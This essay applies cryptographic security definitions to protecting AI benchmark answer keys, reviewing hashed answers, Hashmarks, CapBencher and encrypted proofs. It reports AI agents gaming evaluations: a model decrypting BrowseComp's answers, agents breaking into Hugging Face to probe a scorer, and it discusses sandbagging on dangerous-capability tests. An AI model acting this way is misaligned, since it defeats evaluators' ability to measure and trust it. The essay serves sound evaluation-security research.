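A test can be insecure even if nobody can invert the hash function it uses, because an attacker may get the answer another way. To prove that a test resists shortcuts, its designers first have to state what an attacker sees and may do, and what counts as success. Cryptographers call such a statement a security game. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced the method in the early 1980s to define what it means for a cipher to hide a message.

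### How Goldwasser and Micali defined secrecy

Before Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982), designers of public-key ciphers had mainly tried to stop an eavesdropper from recovering the whole message. The paper compared this protection to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Close friends will still recognise the wearer, and strangers can see height and hair colour. Likewise, a cipher that is hard to break on random numbers might be easy to break on English sentences, or give away every other bit of the message. Goldwasser and Micali wanted a cipher good enough for playing poker over the telephone, where learning even the suit of a hidden card would spoil the game.

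Michael Rabin provided some of the best evidence at the time for a cipher's security. He encrypted messages with the squaring function described earlier and proved that undoing it is as hard as factoring n, the product of the two secret primes. To see why, suppose n is 77 and somebody owns a magic box that returns a square root for 1% of the remainders it receives. The owner can factor n as follows.

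1. Choose a random number, say 5, and square it to get 25.
2. Put 25 into the box. Four numbers below 77 have a square that leaves 25, namely 5, 16, 61 and 72, and nothing about 25 shows which of them the owner chose.
3. If the box returns 16 or 61, subtract 5. The result, 11 or 56, shares a factor with 77.
4. If the box returns 5, 72 or nothing, start again with another number.

If a box decrypts 1% of ciphertexts and half of its answers are useful, each round has a 0.5% chance of success, so the owner needs about 200 rounds to factor n.

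Goldwasser and Micali noticed that the proof fails for a box that works only on real messages, which make up a tiny share of all numbers. If the owner squares a real message, the box returns that same message, which doesn't help with factoring. If the owner squares a random number, the other square roots are almost certainly not messages either, so the box returns nothing. Someone with the box could therefore read every message and still be unable to factor. The knapsack cipher had a similar flaw, because the evidence of hardness covered different inputs from the ones users supplied.

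Goldwasser and Micali's remedy, in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), was to make the eavesdropper's task as easy as possible and prove that it was still too hard. The task has two players. The message-finder studies the public encryption program and picks any two messages. Somebody encrypts one of them, and the line-tapper has to tell which. The cipher is secure if no efficient pair of players can do this noticeably better than by chance. Any cipher that always encrypts a message in the same way fails, because the line-tapper can encrypt both messages and compare. So Goldwasser and Micali encrypted each bit as a fresh random number, which has a square root modulo n if the bit is 0 and none if the bit is 1. They chose the numbers so that, as far as anyone knows, telling the two kinds apart requires the prime factors of n.

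Their proof turns a successful line-tapper into a program that tells these numbers apart. Suppose the line-tapper answers "the first message" 10 percentage points more often for one message than for the other, and the two messages differ in 100 bits. Changing one message into the other a bit at a time takes 100 steps and shifts the rate of that answer by 10 points in total, so at least one step must shift it by 0.1 points or more. The program classifies an unknown number by putting it in the position of the bit that changes at that step, encrypting the other bits as usual and checking how the line-tapper answers.

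Another definition in the 1984 article is closer to what a test needs. The adversary guesses some fact about a message, first blind and then after seeing the message's encryption. The cipher is semantically secure if seeing the encryption doesn't raise the adversary's success rate, even when the adversary chooses the fact. If nine messages in ten are "yes", someone who always guesses "yes" is right 90% of the time even if the cipher leaks nothing. In their 1982 paper, Goldwasser and Micali called the excess over the success rate of the best blind guess the adversary's advantage.

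### The same game for a test

A game for a test can follow the same pattern.

1. The evaluator draws a question x and its answer y from a stated distribution.
2. The evaluator computes a protected key p from the answer, for example a hash, and publishes x and p.
3. The adversary receives x, p, a computing budget t and a list of permitted interfaces, which are the ways it may interact with the test. The list might allow it to compute the hash function and to send the grader one submission.
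4. The adversary submits an answer and wins if the grader accepts it.

The adversary's exploit advantage is its success rate minus the best success rate that any solver with the same budget could reach from the question alone:

exploit advantage = Pr[A wins, given x and p] − max over S of Pr[S wins, given x]

Here A is the adversary, and S ranges over all solvers with budget t.

The subtraction matters more here than it does for a cipher. Nobody without the decryption key should be able to recover an encrypted message, so the right comparison for a cipher is blind guessing, which almost never succeeds on a long message. In a test, a good solver is supposed to recover y from x, so a system that answers 90% of the questions by working them out has done what the designers wanted. If the best solver with the given budget scores 62% from the questions alone, and an adversary who also sees the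 protected answer key scores 65%, the adversary has gained three percentage points from seeing it.

Both sides need the same compute budget, or an adversary could appear to exploit the key just by computing for longer. The budget must also cover preparation, and the evaluator must draw the questions after preparation ends. Otherwise, the "best solver" would be a stored list of answers.

Corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 show how the choice of baseline affects a score. In March 2026, the company found 11 more problems in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, that a group of agents running the model had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents got 8 of the 11 right. The leaks had therefore added about three correct answers, and the reported score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, Anthropic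 found three such problems and marked them wrong without rerunning them, in effect assuming a baseline of zero.

Anthropic compared a system with itself, whereas the definition above compares it with the best possible solver, so the two comparisons can give different results. A weak system that solves 10% of the questions on its own and reaches 60% by attacking the key has no exploit advantage if some other solver with the same budget could score 70% through the intended work. Exploit advantage measures whether attacking the protected key can yield a higher score than the intended work on the same budget. To find out whether a particular system used the key, an evaluator has to run it with and without the key.

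Nobody knows how good the best possible solver is, so nobody can measure exploit advantage directly. Measuring against the best known solver may overestimate the advantage, because a better solver may exist. A proof can avoid this problem by turning the adversary into a solver that never sees the key.

### What a hashed answer gives away

Canetti considered almost exactly this game in *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* (1997). Alice wants to publish a puzzle in the local newspaper, together with a short string that lets readers check their solutions. Readers who haven't solved the puzzle should learn nothing from the string. Ideally, it would be no more useful than phoning an editor who takes any number of calls and says only whether each proposed solution is right or wrong.

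An ordinary one-way function may be infeasible to invert and still reveal half the bits of its input, so it isn't good enough. Canetti also ruled out deterministic functions, since their output is itself information about the input. In a true-or-false test, for instance, plain hashes of the answers would take only two values, and anyone could see which questions have the same answer. He therefore added a fresh random string r to each hash. The evaluator publishes r and H(r, y). Unlike in a commitment, r has to be public from the start so that readers can check their solutions.

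A hashed answer can't be semantically secure, because anyone can hash a guess and compare. If the answer is yes or no, they can try both. Canetti defined a weaker property called oracle security, which requires that whatever someone can learn from the hash, they could also learn by submitting guesses and being told only whether each one is right. A hash modeled as a random oracle has this property, and one can prove it by building the solver that the definition of exploit advantage requires.

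Any adversary A that sees the question and the hash can be turned into a new solver that sees only the question. The solver makes up a random string in place of the hash, gives A the question and the string, answers A's hash computations with more random strings, and submits whatever A submits. What A sees is no different from the real game until A hashes the correct answer. So A with the real hash can do better than this solver only in runs where A hashes the correct answer.

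Suppose that, after reading the question, the best single guess within the budget is right with probability 2^-h. Each of A's trials is a guess of this kind, so if A makes q guesses, including the final submission, its chance of success is at most

q × 2^-h

If the adversary still has 20 bits of uncertainty about the answer after reading the question, each guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and 1,000 guesses succeed at most 1,000/1,048,576 of the time, or about 0.1%. The table gives the corresponding limits for other cases.

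| Bits left after reading the question | 1,000 guesses | 1 million guesses | 1 trillion guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | no limit | no limit |
| 20 | 0.1% | 95% | no limit |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 1.1 million | 91% |
| 60 | 1 in 1.2 quadrillion | 1 in 1.2 trillion | 1 in 1.2 million |

The left-hand column is easy to overestimate. A clear question determines its answer, so a solver with unlimited time has no uncertainty and h is zero. The relevant uncertainty is that of a solver with the stated budget, which depends on how good such solvers are. In the toy test, a solver who knows only the upper limit of 475 needs at most 476 guesses and has a 21% chance of finding the answer within 100.

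The formula also gives a useless limit when applied to easy and hard questions together. Suppose solvers within the budget can answer 30% of the questions outright and have 20 bits of uncertainty about each of the rest. The best single guess is then right at least 30% of the time across all questions, so h is less than 2 and the limit for 1,000 guesses is far above 100%. Treating the two groups separately gives a useful limit. The adversary gets the easy 30% without any help from the hash and at most 0.1% of the other 70%, so its exploit advantage is at most 0.07 percentage points.

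Evaluators can easily underestimate the number of guesses, since an ordinary computer can check about a million candidates a second against a published hash. An answer needs about 50 bits of remaining uncertainty, roughly that of a random 15-digit number, to limit an adversary with a trillion guesses to a 0.1% chance of finding it, and few exam answers have that much. An evaluator who can't change the answers can still make each guess take longer by using a deliberately slow hash function.

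### From a shortcut to an attack on the hash

The limit holds only for an ideal hash. For a real one, the evaluator needs a reduction. Canetti's construction makes one possible by using powers of numbers, as in the Pedersen commitments described earlier. The evaluator applies an ordinary hash function h to the answer y, then picks a random number r and publishes r and r^h(y).

Suppose h(y) is 5 and each power is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. With r = 3, the evaluator publishes 3 and 13, because 3^5 = 243 leaves 13. A reader whose candidate hashes to 4 computes 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12 instead of 13, so the reader knows the candidate is wrong. If the same answer comes up again with r = 2, the evaluator publishes 2 and 9.

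Canetti assumed that if no efficient program can find the answer from related information such as the question, then no efficient program given that information can tell the second number of such a pair from a random power. Now suppose somebody has a shortcut, a program A that recovers the answer from the published pair 5% of the time on questions that no solver can answer within the budget. This is far more often than guessing would allow. The following procedure uses A to break the assumption.

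1. Receive a question x and two numbers u and v, where v is either u^h(y) or a random power of u.
2. Give A the question, with u and v as its published key.
3. Take A's submission a and compute u^h(a).
4. If the result equals v, declare v genuine, and otherwise declare it random.

When v is genuine, A finds the answer 5% of the time, so the procedure classifies v as genuine at least that often. When v is random, almost certainly no answer fits, because even a trillion possible answers would match only a trillion of the more than 10^300 powers that exist with numbers of realistic size. The procedure therefore distinguishes the two cases with an advantage of 5 percentage points, as large as A's success rate, without being given the answer.

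Without the condition that nobody can find the answer from the question alone, the procedure might succeed by solving x and checking the result against v, which would reveal no weakness in the hash. Canetti had to exclude such cases to state his assumption. But a test consists largely of questions that can be solved, so the evaluation game subtracts the solver's score.

Canetti's theorems apply as the numbers grow without limit, so they don't establish exactly how many steps an attack takes at a given size. He proved a simpler version of his scheme, which uses the answer itself as the exponent, secure under the same kind of assumption. But he also mentioned methods that find an exponent of 2k bits in about 2^k steps. With these, finding a 40-bit answer would take about a million steps instead of the trillion that an ideal hash would require. An evaluator who relied on the theorem for the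 simpler version would therefore get only half the expected protection, measured in bits. Hashing the answer first scatters the exponents, so these methods no longer apply directly.

Later researchers studied hashed answers as a way of hiding a program. A point function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on every other, as a grader does when it accepts one exact answer. Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, showed how to publish such a program so that readers can run it but learn little more than they could by trying likely inputs one after another, which is called a dictionary attack. His construction needs a function that no efficient program can invert on more than a small number of its inputs, which is a far stronger requirement than being one-way.

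Wee also proved that some assumption of this strength is necessary. A published checker is a circuit, and finding the answer means finding an input that the circuit accepts, which is an NP-complete problem. If an algorithm could solve that problem noticeably faster than trying every input, no scheme could hide a point function in this sense. Assuming P ≠ NP doesn't rule out such an algorithm, because an algorithm can take more than polynomial time and still be much faster than exhaustive search.

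A checker is easier to hide when the task has an exact answer. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can hide every program in this way, and Wee notes that their result also holds for his weaker definition. A programming task usually has a suite of tests rather than a single correct answer, and an evaluator can't expect a general tool that turns such a suite into a checker that anyone can run without learning from it.

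The idea also extends to releasing information. In *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*, Canetti and Dakdouk built functions that return a hidden string on one correct input and nothing on any other. An evaluator could use one to lock the second half of a question behind the answer to the first. Someone who hasn't solved the first half would have to search through possible answers, so the protection would again depend on how many there are.

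### Interfaces missing from the game

These theorems apply to an adversary who reads the question and the hash, computes, and submits an answer, but not to one who uses an interface that the evaluator left off the list.

In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys for RSA and other systems by measuring how long their computations took. In RSA, the secret is an exponent, and a common way to compute a power performs an extra multiplication for every 1 in the exponent's binary form, so the time taken depends on the key. Security proofs had treated decryption as a single step that takes no time. Kocher's attack didn't require factoring anything, so it did not weaken the assumption behind the cipher.

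A grader can have the same weakness. Suppose the answer is a random code of eight characters, each a letter or a digit, so there are 2.8 trillion possible codes. If the grader compares a submission with the stored code one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, it takes slightly longer when more of the leading characters are correct. An attacker who can measure the delay can work out each character separately and needs at most 36 × 8 = 288 different guesses. Under the formula for guessing, the chance of success after 288 guesses would be about one in 10 billion.

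An AI agent typically has many more interfaces than an eavesdropper. It can read files, run programs and search the web, and it may receive scores for earlier submissions, learning something about the key from each one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 recovered BrowseComp's encrypted answers, whose decryption key was public. No guessing limit applied, because anyone with the encrypted file and the key could decrypt the answers.

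The adversary's main target may be the scorer rather than the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that August that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. A better hash wouldn't protect a scorer from attack.

The theorems also don't cover graders that accept wrong work, but for a different reason. In the toy test, an adversary who submits a list of every number always wins, but so does a solver who has never seen the protected key. The exploit advantage is therefore zero, even though the submission is plainly an exploit. The definition measures only what the adversary gains from p, so an evaluator can prove that this gain is negligible and still have a test that anyone can pass without doing the sum. The same is true when the answer key is wrong.

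### Low scores

Every bound in this section is an upper limit on success. No method of protecting the answers can set a lower limit, because a system that works out the correct answer, 381, can still submit 382. Researchers call this kind of deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

For most benchmarks this hardly matters, since companies want their systems to score well. It matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score can help to justify releasing a model. If a model fails to design a harmful virus in such a test, the evaluator needs to know whether it lacked the ability or didn't use it. Protecting the answer key well makes success good evidence of ability, but it doesn't make failure any better evidence of inability. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 treats potential sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests separately from its checks for exploits in coding tasks.

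Changing the winning condition so that the adversary wins by scoring below its true ability doesn't solve the problem. The evaluator would need to know that ability to decide who had won, and the test was meant to measure it. In the original game, the evaluator only has to check an answer.

### The quarrel over provable security

Cryptographers have argued for years about how much to trust proofs of this kind. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, examined several typical results. They found some of the formal conclusions consistent with common sense and saw convincing reasons to reject others. They concluded that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to the security of real systems and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. Neal Koblitz was one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, but some researchers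 thought the article didn't belong in the journal that published it, according to the journal's *Editor's Note* (2007).

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, had replied to an earlier version in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He called the claims "utterly wrong" and accused the two of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding a quarter-century of research. An online encyclopedia article, Knowledge (XXG)'s *Provable security*, summarizes his main argument as the view that only rigorous analysis is compatible with science. Koblitz returned to the subject in 2007, and *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), a blog post critical of him, links to protest letters from Goldreich, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Hugo Krawczyk.

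Both positions have some merit. Proofs can contain mistakes. In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a proof for OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption with RSA and similar functions, and in 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the proof had a gap. But the episode also supports Goldreich's side, since Shoup could find the gap only because the claim was precise enough to check, and other researchers soon proved that OAEP with RSA was secure after all.

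A correct proof can also guarantee less security than it seems to. Goldwasser and Micali's bit-by-bit argument divides the line-tapper's advantage by five times the length of the message in bits. For a message of 1,000 bits, an attack with an advantage of 10 percentage points becomes a method for classifying numbers that beats a coin toss by only 0.002 percentage points. Making that method reliable takes about 2.5 billion repetitions, or roughly 2^31. If experts believe that classifying the numbers requires 2^80 steps, the theorem rules out only attacks that take fewer than about 2^49 steps, which a single computer could carry out. The cipher may well be much stronger, but the proof doesn't show it.

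The reduction for hashed answers has no such loss and is short and easy to check. A later criticism is more serious for tests. In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), Koblitz and Menezes found surprising uncertainty about the right definitions and argued that even elegant ones overlook many types of attack. Richard Lipton gives an extreme example in *breaking provably secure systems* (2010). A colleague believed he had a formula that expressed the absence of leaks in his operating system. Lipton proved that every function satisfied the formula, so proving it for the operating system would have shown nothing about leaks.

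The standard definitions of security for ciphers improved because attackers kept finding methods the definitions had left out. The 1984 definition assumes an adversary who only listens. In the early 1990s, theorists added adversaries who can send altered messages and see how the receiver responds, and in 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that such an attack worked against the RSA encryption then protecting web traffic. The game for tests is much newer, and its list of interfaces has to cover everything an agent can do on a computer. An evaluator can prove the theorem about hashed answers in an afternoon, but people have to try to break the test to find out whether the list is complete.

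## Hashmarks: publishing answers only as hashes

Tests of dangerous knowledge need more secrecy than most. A public benchmark on biological weapons would give weapon-makers the answers to questions they might ask. If one organisation keeps the whole test to itself, every developer has to bring its models there and trust the result. In *Hashmarks* (2023), Paul Bricman of the company Straumli AI suggested publishing the questions in plain text and the answers only as hashes. Outsiders could then check how much they or their models already know without learning anything new. This in effect applies Canetti's newspaper puzzle to AI, except that a leaked answer could endanger the public as well as spoil the score. The paper described a design, not a finished test, and nobody appears to have published a hashmark since.

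### How experts agree without showing their answers

The protocol involves several experts and an auditor who collects their work.

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes every answer with its question as the salt, and sends the auditor the questions and the hashes.
2. The auditor forwards the questions, without the hashes, to the other experts. They answer the ones they feel sure about, leave the rest empty and hash their answers in the same way.
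3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, and any question for which the hashes differ.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer can now put a question to a model, hash the model's answer with the question and see whether the result matches.

Suppose an expert writes the question "Which chemical element has the symbol W?" and hashes the answer, "tungsten". A second expert who also answers "tungsten" gets the same hash, because both used the question as the salt. If each had drawn a random salt, the auditor couldn't have compared their hashes. A third expert who answers "wolfram", the element's other name, gets an unrelated hash. The auditor can't distinguish a synonym from a mistake, so the auditor drops the question.

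Agreement among the experts is limited evidence that an answer is correct, because if they all make the same error, the wrong answer passes the check. The auditor can't spot the error by reading the key, which contains only hashes. But the hashes don't fully hide the answers from the auditor, since anyone who has a question and its hash can check guesses against it.

Developers grade their own models, so they can claim any score. Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation gave a stated result without revealing its private inputs, would one day solve this problem. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) develops such proofs for benchmark results. They can show that a particular model gave the reported answers, but a proof would still verify if the model underperformed on purpose.

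### Obscure, yet unambiguous

Bricman's rule is that answers should be "obscure, yet unambiguous", the latter because changing one character changes the whole hash. He suggests asking for a chemical's standard name or for its SMILES string, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. But a molecule can have several correct SMILES strings. Ethanol can be CCO, OCC or C(O)C, so the question would have to say which program's standard form to use. Converting every answer to lower case and removing spaces helps with trivial differences, but not with synonyms.

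Hashmarks can't grade essays, proofs or programs, because a correct one can take more forms than anyone could hash in advance. They also can't give partial credit. An evaluator could ask only for the number at the end of a proof, but that would test whether the model can find the number rather than whether it can write the proof. The later section on time-lock puzzles covers the drawbacks of narrowing a task in this way.

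*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, avoids the restriction by encrypting its answers instead of hashing them. Its software decrypts each answer in memory and has a language model judge whether the submission agrees with it, so the wording can vary. But anyone who can run the grader can read the decrypted answers with some effort, so the benchmark's creators also hold back a private set of questions to catch inflated scores.

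Answers have to be hard to guess because attackers can hash candidates until one matches. This conflicts with the first requirement, that each answer have one agreed spelling. Answers that meet it often come from a standard list, such as the elements or the registered names of chemicals, and an attacker can hash every entry. Longer answers are harder to guess, but people can word them in more ways. The agreement step worsens the conflict, since a question survives only if several experts know the answer and write it identically. Long numbers and the SMILES strings of large molecules fit both requirements best, but few questions worth asking have such answers.

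An answer that is hard to guess may still be easy to look up. Models struggle with the 1,000 short factual questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) when working from memory, but they answer nearly all of them correctly when they can use tools. Hashing also stops protecting an answer once someone publishes it in plain text. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent that opened a research paper and found "Copper", the correct answer to its test question, quoted as an example.

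### What a guess costs

To slow down guessing, Bricman turned to hash functions that websites use for passwords. Argon2id, specified in *RFC 9106*, is memory-hard, meaning it fills a large block of memory and keeps reading from it. An attacker running many guesses at once therefore needs a separate block for each. With 128 rehashings and 100 MiB of memory, Bricman got about one hash per minute on one core of an ordinary processor.

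That is 60 million times slower than the million hashes a second assumed earlier for an ordinary computer. In the guessing bound, this slowdown is equivalent to adding about 26 bits to the answer's min-entropy. The salt is public, so it only stops attackers from hashing their guesses before the question appears.

The table gives the time needed to try every candidate for one question. An attacker who tries them in random order needs half as long on average.

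| Possible answers | Candidates | One core, one hash a minute | One graphics card, seven hashes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's first hundred guesses | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 14 seconds |
| The chemical elements | 118 | about 2 hours | 17 seconds |
| A list of a million names | 1,000,000 | 694 days | 40 hours |
| All nine-digit numbers | 1 billion | 1,900 years | 4.5 years |

The last column is a rough estimate. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) reports about 60 Argon2id hashes a second on a high-end graphics card, using 512 MB of memory and three passes over it. The work per hash is roughly proportional to the memory times the number of passes. If Bricman's "rehashings" are passes, his setting needs about eight times as much work, so the same card would compute around seven hashes a second. A card with 24 GB of memory has room for more than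 200 hashes at his setting at once.

Even without graphics cards, attackers can shorten the 694 days by dividing the list among as many cores as they can afford. A thousand cores would finish in 17 hours, for about $830 at five cents per core per hour. Estimates of the cost of a single hash vary widely. *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software* (2025) gives two, and the one based on the electricity that ordinary processors use is more than 100,000 times the one based on cryptocurrency mining.

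The evaluator could make the hash slower still, but that would also slow grading for honest users. Grading one model on 1,000 questions already takes 17 core-hours, and if each hash took ten minutes, it would take a week of core time. The attacker would still need only as many times more computation per question than the grader as there are candidate answers to try. According to the documentation of argon2-cffi, a Python library for Argon2, even a one-second hash won't protect a password that appears on published lists of the 10,000 most common ones. At one minute per hash, trying every password on such a list would take a single core a week.

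### When a model ranks the guesses

Bricman recognised that language models create a threat that password designers didn't have to consider. A model that usually answers a question wrongly may still produce the right answer in its first hundred attempts, and an attacker can hash those attempts before trying other answers. He called this likelihood prioritisation. The protocol's only defence against it is the amount of computation each hash requires.

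Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A user can't normally benefit from all of those correct attempts, because somebody has to pick them out. According to *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), the success rate can't exceed pass@k and reaches it only with a perfect checker. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a model's success rate on a set of real software bugs rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, because tests could identify the working fixes. For tasks without an automatic checker, the usual ways of choosing among attempts stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Factual questions normally have no automatic checker, but publishing a hash of the answer provides one.

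*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such a checker could improve accuracy. The researchers gave three small open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, chosen because the answers were hard to guess and unambiguous, as Bricman requires. The models' single most direct answers were correct 21.2% of the time on average. When the researchers drew 1,000 answers per question and chose among them with the best method that didn't use the answer key, accuracy rose to 23.7%. A perfect checker would have raised it to 44.3%. A hash could serve as that checker, taking at most 17 core-hours per question, and less when the model repeats answers.

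The gap of about 21 percentage points between the last two figures is a rough estimate of how much Gekhman and colleagues' models would gain from published hashes. It is probably too high, because a better method of choosing might close part of the gap without the key, and because the researchers' checker accepted different wordings of the same answer, which a hash would reject. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported a larger gap for Llama 3 8B in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*. The model's top-ranked candidate was right 17.2% of the time, and at least one of its top five was right 57.9% of the time. But they counted a candidate as right if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so their figures are weak evidence about exact matches.

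A hashmark also gets weaker as models improve. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models answering factual questions with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised pass@k in every combination of model and dataset, for up to 100 attempts, and nearly doubled it in some cases. If an auditor had chosen questions that models could not guess without reasoning, the hashmark would have lost some of that protection once models could reason, even if the hash function and the price of computing stayed the same.

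### Does the attacker already know the answer?

Bricman replied that a hashmark only has to make the answers harder to extract than to obtain some other way. Extraction may be harder for a random-looking string, but when it takes two hours on one core, few other sources would be easier. He also suggested that if a model produces the right answer within a hundred attempts, it already has the knowledge to a limited extent, so the attacker gains less than it seems.

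He saw the problem with the second reply himself. A program that tries every possible string will also find the answer, but nobody would say the program knew it. He therefore proposed treating knowledge as a matter of degree, measured by how efficiently a system narrows down the candidates.

Suppose there are a million equally likely answers, and a model ranks the right one among its top hundred. It has reduced the uncertainty from about 20 bits to fewer than 7. An attacker can remove the rest by checking each candidate against the published hash. That takes an afternoon, while testing a hundred candidates in a laboratory might take months and use a lot of material. The attacker therefore learns the part that was hardest to get, even though Bricman's stated aim was to keep third parties from acquiring more knowledge than they had.

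The number of guesses a model needs is a reasonable measure of what it knows, and a developer could usefully report it. But the reply gives no reason to think that the answer will stay secret once its hash is published.

Bricman also expected that a hash would be of little use for training a model to find dangerous answers, because it marks each attempt as completely right or completely wrong. This argument is much weaker now that developers routinely train models by rewarding answers that a program can check. All-or-nothing rewards are enough as long as the model is sometimes right. The slow hash does make such training require more computation, though the trainer needs to hash each distinct answer only once.

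### What the questions give away

A question with exactly one acceptable answer has to be specific, and those specifics can give information away. For example, a question might ask which additive keeps a certain compound from decomposing above a certain temperature. Anyone who reads the question learns that decomposition is an obstacle, at what temperature it begins, and that an additive prevents it. The more ambiguity an expert removes from a question, the more it reveals, and hashing the answer doesn't prevent this.

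Even a vague question can point people towards a dangerous subject. According to an article Bricman cites on al-Qaeda's computer files, the group turned to biological weapons after its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that such weapons were easy to make. He also worries that visibly hiding the answers would make people more eager to find them.

His main remedy was to publish many questions, most of them harmless, so that attackers would waste effort on the wrong ones. But this makes the score harder to interpret. If 100 of 1,000 questions are serious, a model that scores 90% may have failed every serious one, and a model that scores 10% may have answered all of them correctly. Another idea was to release the questions in stages, with the answers to each stage providing the decryption key for the next. But attackers would then concentrate on the first stage, which is still in plain text,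 and anyone who guessed its answers could read on.

Later designers have mostly changed or withheld the questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, asks about precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge instead of the knowledge itself. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) leaves specialised hazard terms out of its prompts so that they can be shared, and acknowledges that this makes the prompts less effective. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models disclose harmful biomedical details, publishes cleaned-up descriptions of 24 scenarios, with placeholders for the sensitive details. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), described in a later section, hides the questions even from the model's owner.

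### CapBencher: a known ceiling on honest scores

If the aim is only to catch inflated scores, answers can be published without a hash function or a hardness assumption. *CapBencher*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, adds a random choice to each question, so even a perfect system can expect to match only a known share of the published answers. A score well above that share suggests the system has memorised the answers.

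*How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers*, a poster by Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane on an earlier version, illustrates the method with the question "What is 3 times 6?" The benchmark's creator adds an instruction to add or subtract 1 at random, privately does the same, and publishes the result, say 19. A model that can multiply gets 18 and submits either 17 or 19, so it matches the published answer half the time. Always adding 1 doesn't help, because across many questions the creator will have subtracted 1 about half the time. No amount of computing helps either, because nothing in the question depends on the creator's choice.

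A model that saw the published answers in training can repeat 19. On 1,000 such questions, a perfect model that never saw the published answers would match 500 of them on average, with a less than 0.1% chance of matching 550 or more. A score of 550 is therefore strong evidence of a leak, and anyone can run this test without access to the model's inner workings.

Ishida and colleagues tried the method on nine established benchmarks, including BoolQ, which would not work as a hashmark because its answers are only yes or no. The randomised versions ranked models almost exactly as the originals did. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.96, meaning that about 98% of pairs of models came out in the same order. When the researchers trained models on the published answers, scores rose above the ceiling, and a 14-billion-parameter model needed fewer passes through the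 data to exceed it than a 3-billion-parameter one. The test could also detect training on a translated copy of the benchmark, more easily when the languages were similar. In another experiment, an automated search repeatedly merged existing models and kept the combinations that scored best. This feedback alone raised some scores above 50%.

The ceiling makes scores less precise. A model that would get 60% of the original questions right would average about 30% on the randomised version, so an evaluator can estimate the original score by doubling the result. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that estimate is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 for the original version. Offering four numbers to add instead of two lowers the ceiling to 25%, which exposes memorisation sooner but raises the standard error to about 4.5 points.

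The alarm also misses moderate cheating by weak models. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions and has memorised the published answers to a random fifth of them. On average, it will match all of that fifth and 20% of the rest, for a score of 36%. An evaluator who doubles this score will estimate that the model can solve 72% of the questions, and the alarm won't go off because 36% is well under the 50% ceiling. The same model could memorise more than a third of the answers before its expected score reached that ceiling.

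CapBencher also offers far less secrecy than a hashmark. Any reader can infer from the published 19 that the true answer is 18 or 20. That hardly matters for arithmetic, but if the question asked for a temperature in a dangerous process, a value wrong by one degree would probably be just as useful as the right one.

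## First Proof: new mathematics questions with encrypted answers

Hashmarks can't grade mathematical proofs, but eleven mathematicians tried another way of keeping answers secret while the questions were public. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), they published ten questions from their own unpublished research. They posted encrypted proofs on 5 February 2026 and released the decrypted versions on 13 February. Four of them have since run two more rounds, with stricter rules and less cryptography.

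### A week with the questions but without the proofs

Most of the questions came from lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. One was whether every network contains a fairly large set of points with few links among them, in a precise algebraic sense. Each question had a proof of about five pages or less, which its author said had never appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum.

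Some mathematics benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, keep most of their problems private. The First Proof organisers needed to keep only the authors' proofs secret. They wanted anyone to be able to inspect the questions, and they wanted models to search the internet freely, as working mathematicians do.

Encryption achieved this for a limited period. A model that found the posted file would have needed to break the cipher or obtain the key, which, unlike BrowseComp's, stayed secret until the release date. Eight days is very little time to break a modern cipher. A leak was far more likely to come from an author's laptop, an email or a conversation with a collaborator.

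The authors could have kept the proofs just as secret by not posting them at all. Posting the encrypted file added evidence that they already had the proofs when they asked the questions.

### What a dated ciphertext shows

If a reader saves a copy of the encrypted file (the ciphertext) on 5 February, receives the key on 13 February and decrypts the file to find a complete proof, the authors almost certainly had that proof on 5 February. Without such evidence, an evaluator could publish ten unsolved questions, wait for somebody to solve them and claim to have known the answers all along. Abouzaid and colleagues state that they released the same proofs they encrypted. To check this, a reader needs a saved copy or a date recorded by a third party, because whoever runs a website can replace the files on it.

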